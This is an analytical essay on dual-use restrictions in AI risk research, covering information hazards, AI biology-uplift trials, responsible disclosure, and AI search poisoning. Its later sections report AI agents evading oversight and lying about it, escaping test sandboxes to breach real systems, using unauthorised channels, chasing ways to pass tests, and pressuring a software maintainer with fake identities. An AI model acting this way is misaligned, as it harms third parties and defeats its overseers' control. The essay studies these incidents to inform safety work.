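# Dual-use restrictions on AI risk research: policy analysis and operational work

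## Dual use, information hazards and AI risk research

AI risk research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or through their own behaviour, and how to prevent it. Much of it is desk work, such as forecasts, studies of past incidents and proposals for law. Some questions can't be answered this way, so researchers build something dangerous, or close to it, to see how it behaves. Governments, companies, journals and the researchers themselves restrict such work and its publication. Much of the vocabulary they use comes from biology and weapons research, where scientists faced the same problem earlier.

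Two studies of the worry that an AI chatbot could help a person with little training make a biological weapon show the contrast. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is a desk study from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. It draws on past attacks, comparable rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists. The resulting model links six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

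Righetti estimated that if future AI systems put the laboratory skill within reach of another ten percentage points of science and engineering graduates, and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without new safeguards. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%. None of these estimates involved laboratory work.

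In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices try laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had AI models and half had the internet alone, and the two groups completed the tasks at about the same low rate. Righetti is also a senior author of this trial, which makes sense because the ten percentage points in the 2025 model are an assumption that only a trial of this kind could replace with a measurement.

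Righetti's report is policy-level analysis, which describes a risk, its likelihood, its consequences and possible responses without carrying out the risky method or explaining how to. The trial is a mild form of operational execution, since the participants worked on stand-ins for the dangerous task. Operational execution means carrying out a risky method or producing the means to do so, such as a working tool, a dangerous model or a usable procedure. Operational detail is information specific enough to help someone carry out a harmful act, and the write-up of either kind of work can include it or leave it out.

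Both studies are about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful or hazardous task with an AI system or a publication than without it. Uplift therefore depends on what the person can use in the baseline condition. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) sets the baseline at a novice with internet access, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

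Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. So much qualifies that the label is a weak guide to what anyone should restrict, unless someone also says whom a result would help and by how much. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that even a finding about how a common medicine works could help someone trying to defeat the medicine, while a finding that looks dangerous may prove useful because it warns people of a threat. They see no clear boundary around a set of facts that serve only harm. The same fact can be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state and useless to a lone terrorist who lacks the equipment to act on it.

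### The risks under study

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest current account of the dangers in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. Researchers run hazardous experiments mostly to study malicious use and malfunctions.

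They report that AI systems can give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that attackers already use AI in real cyber operations. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build weapons. In later research, published in July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models. Fifteen returned information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance", according to Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point.

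The most serious malfunction scenario is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In laboratory settings built by researchers, models told to pursue a goal above all else have disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done. Evidence about dangerous AI behaviour often comes from researchers who deliberately produce such behaviour, so a rule against producing it would also remove much of the evidence.

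The law limits the evidence on how AI could help with biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study this directly may break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers often measure "benign proxy tasks" instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and extrapolate to the dangerous case. Some evaluators withhold their results altogether. Policymakers are therefore short of data on some of the worst outcomes.

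### Information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), is the source of the standard vocabulary for harm done by knowledge. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information also does damage, but correction, the remedy for it, doesn't work on true information. Because the definition includes information that might spread, an unpublished result is already a hazard if someone may gain access to it.

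Bostrom classified information hazards by the harm they cause, from arming an enemy to spoiling the end of a film, and by the form in which the information travels. Four of these forms are relevant here.

A data hazard is a risk posed by specific information. Bostrom's examples are the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; an everyday example is the combination of a safe. Most people mean data hazards when they speak of dangerous information, and these hazards overlap heavily with operational detail.

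An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. A sufficiently skilled physicist who had the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb already had most of the guidance they needed and could work out the rest. Proof that something is possible can have the same effect. Once the United States had exploded a nuclear bomb, every other government knew that a programme to build one could succeed.

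Attention hazards arise even from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, so anyone who points out the potent ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom describes as rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may likewise conclude that the idea is worth having.

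A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom describes this category more loosely than his others. His examples include a firm's way of organising itself, which a rival imitates, and a bad role model whom people emulate without noticing. The information is in the pattern, even if nobody has written it down. A research team that shows how a small group organised a hazardous project may supply a template even if it withholds every technical parameter.

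Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not try to measure how common or serious the harms are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is also dangerous and societies may already invest too little in knowledge. People who cite his typology to justify secrecy tend to need a separate argument that the harm is large enough to warrant it.

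### Hazards in policy writing

Data hazards are mostly a problem for people who do operational work, but an author can create an idea hazard or an attention hazard with a text that contains no method.

Lewis and colleagues recount the oldest case in this literature. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japanese officials took it as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Al-Qaida is a better-documented case. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reproduces a message about biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, sent a colleague in April 1999. Zawahiri wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, the group had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent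 statements of concern about how simple they were to produce. The two men started a programme the following month.

A judgement about likelihood caught Zawahiri's attention, and policy-level analysis routinely contains such judgements. Bostrom inferred that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND published nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attack, including protection for certain biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A list of what to protect also shows an attacker what is worth obtaining.

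Some scientists are very strict about information hazards. A 2018 article, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, contains a paragraph with no citations and notes that the omission is deliberate, arguing that each link to a public hazard makes the next misuse a little easier. But readers cannot check a claim without its source, which is a considerable drawback when the claim is that a danger is real and deserves funding.

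Attention hazards have not done much harm so far, judging by the record of terrorism. Al-Qaida's programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and Bergen's history in CTC Sentinel mostly describes failures by groups with far more. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Islamic State at one point ruled more people than live in New York City but managed only crude chlorine devices and weak mustard gas. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, were the work of a US government weapons researcher, who would have known about anthrax without reading a policy paper. Public warnings may have given the groups a motive, but did not supply the skill, equipment and materials they lacked.

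Bergen still expects AI and synthetic biology to lower these barriers. If he is right, the reassuring record is a poor guide to future risk, because a sentence that points a would-be attacker in a promising direction matters more when the attacker has competent help. Writing abstractly reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so a policy author still has to consider what a hostile reader would learn from the emphasis alone. It is just as easy to make the mistake of saying too little, since a government is unlikely to fund defences against a threat that nobody is willing to name.

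### Doing the work, publishing it, sharing it

Arguments about hazardous research often conflate three decisions: whether to do the work, whether to publish it, and who may have the results. The mousepox dispute of 2001 is a good example. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations altered a mouse virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Because the virus is related to smallpox, the result raised fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

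According to Lewis and colleagues, another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Other critics objected to the paper because they thought the information could only endanger people. Still others welcomed it because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. The first group was judging the experiment, while the others were judging its publication. A journal that refused the paper would have satisfied the critics of publication but not those who thought the experiment needless. Stories also circulated of scientists who did the work but, after a surprising result, threw out their virus stocks and never published.

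On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The case is an unusually clear example of how decisions about whether to do the work, what to publish and who gets access can be made independently. The companies test for such abilities to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. They disclosed that the weaknesses exist but withheld the methods and the exact timeline of discovery. They also told the US government promptly and limited access to the details to a small group. The announcement was itself an idea hazard, because it revealed to capable cryptanalysts that there was something to find, but the companies accepted that risk to speed up the move to newer standards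 that do not share the flaw.

The three decisions also differ in how easy they are to reverse. A laboratory that declines to run an experiment can run it later, and a company that shares a result with a few readers can later share it with more, but publication cannot be undone. This is one reason Lewis and colleagues want scientists to consider the hazard before the work begins, an approach that US rules on biological research partly follow. Their other reason is that a public dispute over whether to suppress a finished result draws attention to it.

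### Why AI blurs the older categories

A biologist can usually publish a result without handing out the means of acting on it. Someone who has the genetic sequence of a virus, for example, still needs skill, equipment and materials to make the virus. With AI, publishing the information may itself provide the means. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, are information that anyone with suitable computers can copy like any other file and run as a working tool. Bengio and colleagues stress that once a developer has released the weights, no one can recall them and users can strip out the safeguards.

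Purpose is no easier to determine. A general-purpose model that helps with drug discovery may also help with poisons, and automated searches for software flaws help both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Even a specialised tool can quickly be turned to a harmful use. According to CTC Sentinel, a Swiss government institute for protection against weapons of mass destruction asked the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in 2022 whether AI for drug discovery could generate new chemical agents. A scientist answered this policy question by setting the company's model to look for toxic compounds. The work moved from analysis to execution in less than a working day, and the model generated thousands of candidates. As the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out, this did not establish whether a chemist could make any of them, or whether they would be stable and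 effective.

The AI systems under study can now do research themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe AI "co-scientists" that generate hypotheses, design experiments and have rediscovered unpublished findings. A capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can perform a particular task, can therefore produce new knowledge as well as measure the system. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether their models could break cryptography, the tests uncovered real weaknesses in systems that people use every day.

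## Where policy analysis ends and execution begins

Researchers can work cautiously but publish carelessly, or the reverse. Someone who does only desk research can still write a usable plan for an attack. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did nearly the opposite in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They planted invented facts on the public web to test whether AI search services, which answer questions in prose and cite web pages as support, would repeat them. The experiment ran on services that people use every day, but the paper consists mostly of counts and percentages.

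At least four things therefore matter: what the researchers do, whether the people affected agreed to it, what the work is for, and how much detail the write-up contains. A project can count as analysis in one respect and execution in another.

### From reasoning to live systems

The safest work is reasoning from existing evidence, as in Righetti's estimate of the risk from AI-assisted bioterrorism. It has no effect on the world until someone reads the result. Running a simulation also harms nobody, and US policy on hazardous biology has largely exempted purely computational work. But a simulation's output may be worth stealing, as with the toxic compounds that a drug-discovery model proposed entirely on a computer.

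In a contained experiment, the dangerous activity actually takes place, but behind a barrier such as a sealed laboratory or a computer network with no outside connection. Work on live systems has no such barrier, so people outside the project bear part of the risk.

Researchers can be wrong about which of these they are doing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised systems belonging to three real organisations during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the tests gave the models a fictional scenario in which they had to break into another machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions described the setting as simulated and without internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, the test environment did have internet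 access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed.

A week earlier, OpenAI had reported that its own models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during an evaluation. The models had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A reviewer who asked only what the tests were meant to reach would have approved both companies' tests. Checking the configuration would have caught Anthropic's mistake but not OpenAI's, so a plan for a contained experiment also has to allow for a model that finds its own way out.

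### Permission

None of those organisations had agreed to take part. When the owner of a system agrees, breaking into it is ordinary security work, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws through "bug bounty" programmes. A dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, concerns how far such permission extends. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months before the dispute.

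*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI agents from the startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside testers. Its draft report says that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said that it never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

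Cathedral presents the result as a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to get into one of the most advanced of them. It says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with best practice in security research. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated what the findings mean for national security, did not fully follow the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's retelling of a *Washington Post* report, gives the fullest account and adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If that is right, the 12 hours in the headline cover only the successful part of a longer attempt.

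Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company cut off access the same day, informed federal officials and kept the affected software switched off until its suppliers confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion supports the finding but has no bearing on whether Cathedral kept to the rules. In late October the report was still a draft and neither side had named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders could not check either account.

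Both companies seem to accept that permission to test has limits, but they disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within them. A tester has to show that a way in exists, and opening more records after that adds risk but little evidence. A complete log matters because without one the owner has only the tester's word for what happened. Anthropic's invitation to test its defences also does not amount to consent from the customers and partners whose contact details were in the systems Cathedral entered.

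A month later, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) described less contentious research by the firm Alt Security. In controlled experiments, the firm found dozens of flaws in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced to let AI assistants interact with other computer systems. It reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Five flaws that it had made public had fixes, but many that it had reported privately did not yet. Controlled experiments avoid harming bystanders, but they cannot show that a particular company's defences fail in practice, which Cathedral's exercise was meant to show.

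The AI search experiment affected anyone who asked about an invented subject. Nobody can get consent from the whole public, so Liu and colleagues tried to limit the harm. They avoided health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people, and deleted their own posts within four weeks of each phase. Afterwards they told all ten AI search services about the findings, and six acknowledged the report. They do not claim that the sites where the posts appeared endorsed the work. These precautions are reasonable for claims about a fictitious keyboard, but they would be a poor substitute for consent if the invented facts concerned a medicine.

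### Purpose and actionability

Yuval Elbar, one of the Alt Security researchers, told Matthews that the discoveries were frightening, "But I'm the good guy." He may well be, but the claim is of little use to a reviewer, because almost everyone who does hazardous research gives a protective reason for it, often mixed with other reasons. People familiar with Cathedral's plans told the *Post* that it wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers. Cathedral also sells security tools, and according to 凤凰网, three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. This commercial interest makes Cathedral's purpose hard to establish, though it doesn't make the warning insincere.

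People with different purposes may also do the same thing. For their study, Liu and colleagues paid $14 to a marketing firm that offers to raise clients' visibility in AI search, and the firm published an invented research topic much as the researchers had been doing.

An author's good intentions also don't prevent readers from misusing the work. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) recounts that Zawahiri copied methods for al-Qaida's anthrax programme from articles in leading scientific and medical journals.

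A better test is actionability, meaning how much a competent reader could do with the text. Atanda and colleagues include a version of this test in their framework for a biosecurity centre at RAND. They concentrate on information that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat with broad consequences, a phrase taken from US policy on dual-use research. An advantage of this test is that a specialist reviewing a draft can apply it by listing what is still missing and estimating how hard it would be to supply.

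However, the specialist's answer depends on which reader they imagine. A gap that a trained virologist would fill in an afternoon might stop a novice permanently, and a capable AI model may fill it for both. A judgement about what counts as a minor modification therefore goes out of date as models improve. Actionability is also separate from severity, since instructions for a harmless prank are actionable. The test misses attention hazards, such as the public warnings that first drew Zawahiri to biological weapons.

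### One finding at five levels of detail

The AI search study's findings can appear as a conclusion, aggregate measurements, a mechanism, a procedure or a working tool.

A person with no special access can get invented material into the answers of AI search services. A regulator learns from this conclusion that the problem exists and involves no hacking, so laws against computer intrusion may not cover it. A would-be manipulator learns almost nothing, because Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that already advertise influence over AI answers as a service.

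Aggregate measurements show how large the problem is. Eight of the ten services cited an invented concept within a week. In a repeat with ten other invented topics, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited the planted pages and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The effect was much weaker for a question that was already widely debated. Once services began citing the planted pages, 3.5% of their answers to that question repeated a planted detail, compared with 32.2% for the invented concept. Some services kept citing the pages for days after the researchers deleted them.

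A regulator can tell from these figures that obscure subjects probably need more protection than familiar ones, although the study did not isolate the cause. The regulator can also see that ordering a site to remove a page won't clean up the answers immediately. A manipulator learns the rough odds of success, which might help them decide whether to try.

The mechanism is a gap between two sets of controls. The AI company chooses which sources to cite, other companies decide who may write for those sources, and neither is responsible for the combination. This is perhaps the most useful point in the paper for a regulator, because it means that an audit of either side alone would miss the problem. A manipulator would also learn where to look, but would still have to work out the details.

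A procedure would specify where to place material, in what form and how much of it. This would add little to a regulator's understanding, but it is most of what a manipulator would otherwise pay for. The people who legitimately need it are engineers at the AI search companies, who have to reproduce an attack to test a defence. The researchers therefore told the ten services privately which strategies had worked best.

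A working tool removes the remaining labour. The researchers built one program that records which sources the services cite and another that helps to write, publish and track planted material. A regulator could use the first to repeat the measurements after the services change, but the second would mainly be useful to someone who wanted to plant material.

Liu and colleagues published the first three levels and said they would not release their content templates or any tooling that would make misuse easier. They gave three reasons for publishing the rest: a market for the technique already exists, defenders need the numbers more than manipulators do, and without the numbers nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The $14 purchase is good evidence that the market exists, although it was only one purchase. The marketing firm had 13 posts online within half an hour, and an AI search service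 cited one of them within another hour.

The paper withholds less than it seems to. The methods section describes the general form of the posts, the appendix prints the invented claims, and a table rates 22 publishing platforms by how easily a newcomer can use them. A patient reader could reconstruct a fair part of the procedure from these. That probably does little harm when anyone can buy the service for $14, but a pathogen paper that disclosed as much of its procedure would have revealed much of what it was meant to withhold. Reviewers therefore need to read the methods and appendices as well as the statement about what is missing.

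### Hard cases

The AI search study also shows how harmless facts can become hazardous in combination. The researchers counted 17,211 citations to learn which sites the services rely on, which is ordinary media research. They also tested how hard it is to open an account and post on 22 platforms, which anyone can find out by trying, and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers. Neither result would worry a reviewer, but together they show where someone could easily post material that the services might cite. Zawahiri did something similar when he drew on articles from several journals whose editors had no reason to consider them together.

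Ordinary review works badly here because reviewers consider one paper at a time. It makes little sense to suppress the separate facts, which are useful and mostly public, and in the AI search case suppressing the combination would have meant suppressing the finding. The most practical person to make the check is whoever first combines the facts, since they are the first who can see the hazard. This gets harder as AI systems make it easy to search a whole literature for facts that fit together, because the combination may then come from a user's passing question, with no author or editor to consider it.

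Threat models that rank dangers create attention hazards even if they contain no method. Liu and colleagues concede that malicious actors could use the "high-value targets" they identify. More specific rankings reveal more. The US government's advisory board on biosecurity names seven categories of experiment that call for special care, and Atanda and colleagues reprint the list. The mousepox experiment would fit one of them. The categories describe outcomes in general terms, and scientists could not follow the policy if the list were secret. But a table that scored particular organisms, products or installations by how easily someone could exploit them would belong with procedures, even if it didn't explain how to exploit them.

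Evaluation questions also vary in how risky they are to publish. The 120 questions that Liu and colleagues put to the AI search services are all online, which is harmless because they ask about things like which brand of leggings lasts longer in the wash. Specialists testing whether a model could help with a weapon have to ask about the steps they consider difficult. Even without the answers, a full set of such questions might outline the project and reveal its bottlenecks.

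The RAND framework has a related problem. Its 26 screening questions are harmless in themselves, but the answers given in a safety review describe the dangerous information, who might exploit it, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone would detect the misuse, so the completed form may be the document that most needs protection.

Negative results differ in how much they help an attacker. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI models did about as badly as those without, is informative for policy but of little use to anyone planning an attack. A report that a particular method failed is useful to an attacker, who can then skip that method. In the AI search study, one service never cited the planted pages in either the first week-long test or the repeat, and one way of publishing the pages had achieved nothing after 40 posts. A regulator would want to know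 why that service never cited the pages, but a manipulator would only need the result itself to choose a different service.

Hiding failures can also do harm. Other scientists may repeat a hazardous experiment that was never going to work, and a literature made up only of successes makes the danger look greater than it is. Researchers can often report how many attempts failed without identifying them.

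### Sorting a project

Five questions separate most policy analysis from most operational execution.

1. What could the work reach if its barriers failed? If the answer includes live systems, dangerous organisms or other people's data, the project is execution, whatever the plan calls it.
2. Have the people it could affect agreed to this particular act, and can they check afterwards what happened?
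3. Could a competent reader use the planned text to cause serious harm with no more than minor changes? If so, the text is operational even if its author never left a desk.
4. Does the text rank specific targets, or join facts that nobody had joined before?
5. Would a less detailed version answer the same policy question? If it would, the extra detail needs a justification of its own.

The list leaves out the purpose of the work, which matters later, when someone has to decide whom to trust with the results. If all the answers are reassuring, the project can proceed like any other scholarship. If only the text causes concern, the researchers can often do the work and publish less of it. The framework by Atanda and colleagues has two such outcomes between no restriction and not doing the research: publishing the results without the methods or sensitive data, and sharing them only with selected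 people who need to know.

The questions do not identify texts that are dangerous only because of the attention they attract. They also give little guidance when specialists disagree about what a competent reader could do, or when harm is very unlikely but would be catastrophic. Atanda and colleagues score likelihood and impact from one to five, and warn that the lowest likelihood score can cover both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. The expected harm differs a hundredfold between the two, so they recommend a separate calculation for unlikely but catastrophic harms.

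Another difficulty with capability evaluations is that nobody knows beforehand what the model will find. When Anthropic and OpenAI began testing their models on cryptography, the answer to the third question would have depended on whether the models succeeded. Under the RAND framework, research teams repeat the whole assessment at the end of a project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards.

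## What experiments add to policy, and what they risk

Governments can deal with a good part of AI risk without anyone running a hazardous experiment. Rules on reporting serious incidents, liability for damage and minimum computer security do not depend on exactly what the newest model can do, so people can draft and criticise them using past accidents and ordinary reasoning. Rules that take effect only when an AI system becomes dangerous enough are harder, because someone has to find out how dangerous the system is.

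### Where desk work runs out

Forecasts of AI capability go out of date fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own, defined as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In May AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A planner who relied on the November figure would expect the tasks to become almost three times as long in a year, while the February figure implies almost six times. The planner could not have found this error by reasoning from the November figure, however carefully.

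Rules with capability thresholds have a similar problem, because nobody can apply them without testing the model. OpenAI's internal rules class a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before it released its Astra model, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards in response. Lawmakers could tie their rules to something easier to observe, such as the computing power used in training, but the rules would then cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

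Experiments also test the claims of interested parties. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate how safe their models are and, when they want investment, how powerful. People who warn about AI can exaggerate too. Two trials of whether AI helps novices with biology show how much the answer depends on what the researchers measure.

### Novices at a screen and at a bench

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating from task to task between AI access and the internet alone. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computational task, with or without AI. People in the AI condition could compare answers from several of the leading models of mid-2025. Participants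 had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Six of the eight task sets were questions on subjects such as virology and molecular biology, and two were longer computational work. AI access raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain of slightly more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

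The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. It scored 27.7% on a test of practical virology, against 5.1% for the group without AI, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a test about human pathogens. On the eighth, a long virology task, the people without AI scored 58.2% and those with it 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, so AI had less to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

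Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices. More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than the novices did with AI. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%.

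The study has several weaknesses. Only ten people did the written tasks, some participants had evaluated AI models before, and everyone knew whether they had AI. A few participants found some of the questions online. Zhang and colleagues also emphasize that 89.6% of participants with AI didn't indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but this is weaker evidence than if those participants had said they had no difficulty. Most importantly, nobody in the study handled a cell or a virus.

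Hong and colleagues tested that part in the summer of 2025, with models of the same generation. Their novices had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and no technical help from staff. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks, which 5.2% of people with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also tended to get further into tasks it did not finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

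Hong and colleagues suggest that test questions written by experts make AI look more useful to novices than it is. Experts use the right technical terms in their questions, while a beginner at a laboratory bench may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Keeping cells free of contamination is also easier to learn from a video than from a paragraph.

The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people finished the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI could have raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, the upper end of the confidence interval. Righetti assumed about the same gain for future systems in the bioterrorism model, and the trial was too small to replace that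 assumption.

A regulator might conclude from the screen-based study alone that expertise was no longer much of a barrier, or from the laboratory trial alone that AI had hardly changed anything. Both studies used models that were well over a year old by December 2026.

Neither team published a usable biological procedure for causing harm. Zhang and colleagues accept that their paper creates an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that AI can substitute for some expertise. They published anyway because they judged that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who design training, access controls and oversight. They reported aggregate results and left out operational detail. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and authorised publication, although two of the trial's funders each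 had a representative on the board. Both decisions to publish look sound, because a would-be attacker would learn from the scores mainly that chatbots are worth consulting, which was already widely known by 2026.

### When the test causes the accident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence for not running some experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of whether several models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see the models' full ability. The model mainly responsible for the break-in that followed was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

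Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into one other outside service. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though the company found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, but none of this improved their scores.

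One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took some systems offline and repaired them after an outage in early July, then resumed the tests. It noticed the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports OpenAI's finding that its own training may have reinforced some of the behaviour.

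OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights and paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Untrusted code from models must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. Automated monitors, which had not covered the July tests, now read the reasoning capable models write while using tools in training and evaluation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

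Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excludes the May warning and the 27 June decision to let the test continue, the events most relevant to whether OpenAI should have stopped earlier.

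Government testers can have the same kind of accident. Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, agents in an AISI cyber test began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

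AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off their misuse filters, which it describes as common practice in the field. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. Hazardous work can become normal in this way, without anyone deciding that the new level of danger is acceptable. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitors that can block an agent's actions during a test. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, because some instructions had wrongly led the agents to conclude that their tasks had none.

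Even a test that goes well leaves behind dangerous material that a thief would want. This may include a model without its safeguards, records of successful attacks and a list of unfixed flaws. Experiments can also advance the capability they study. For example, a cyber test that scores attacks automatically could, with few changes, be used to train models to carry out attacks.

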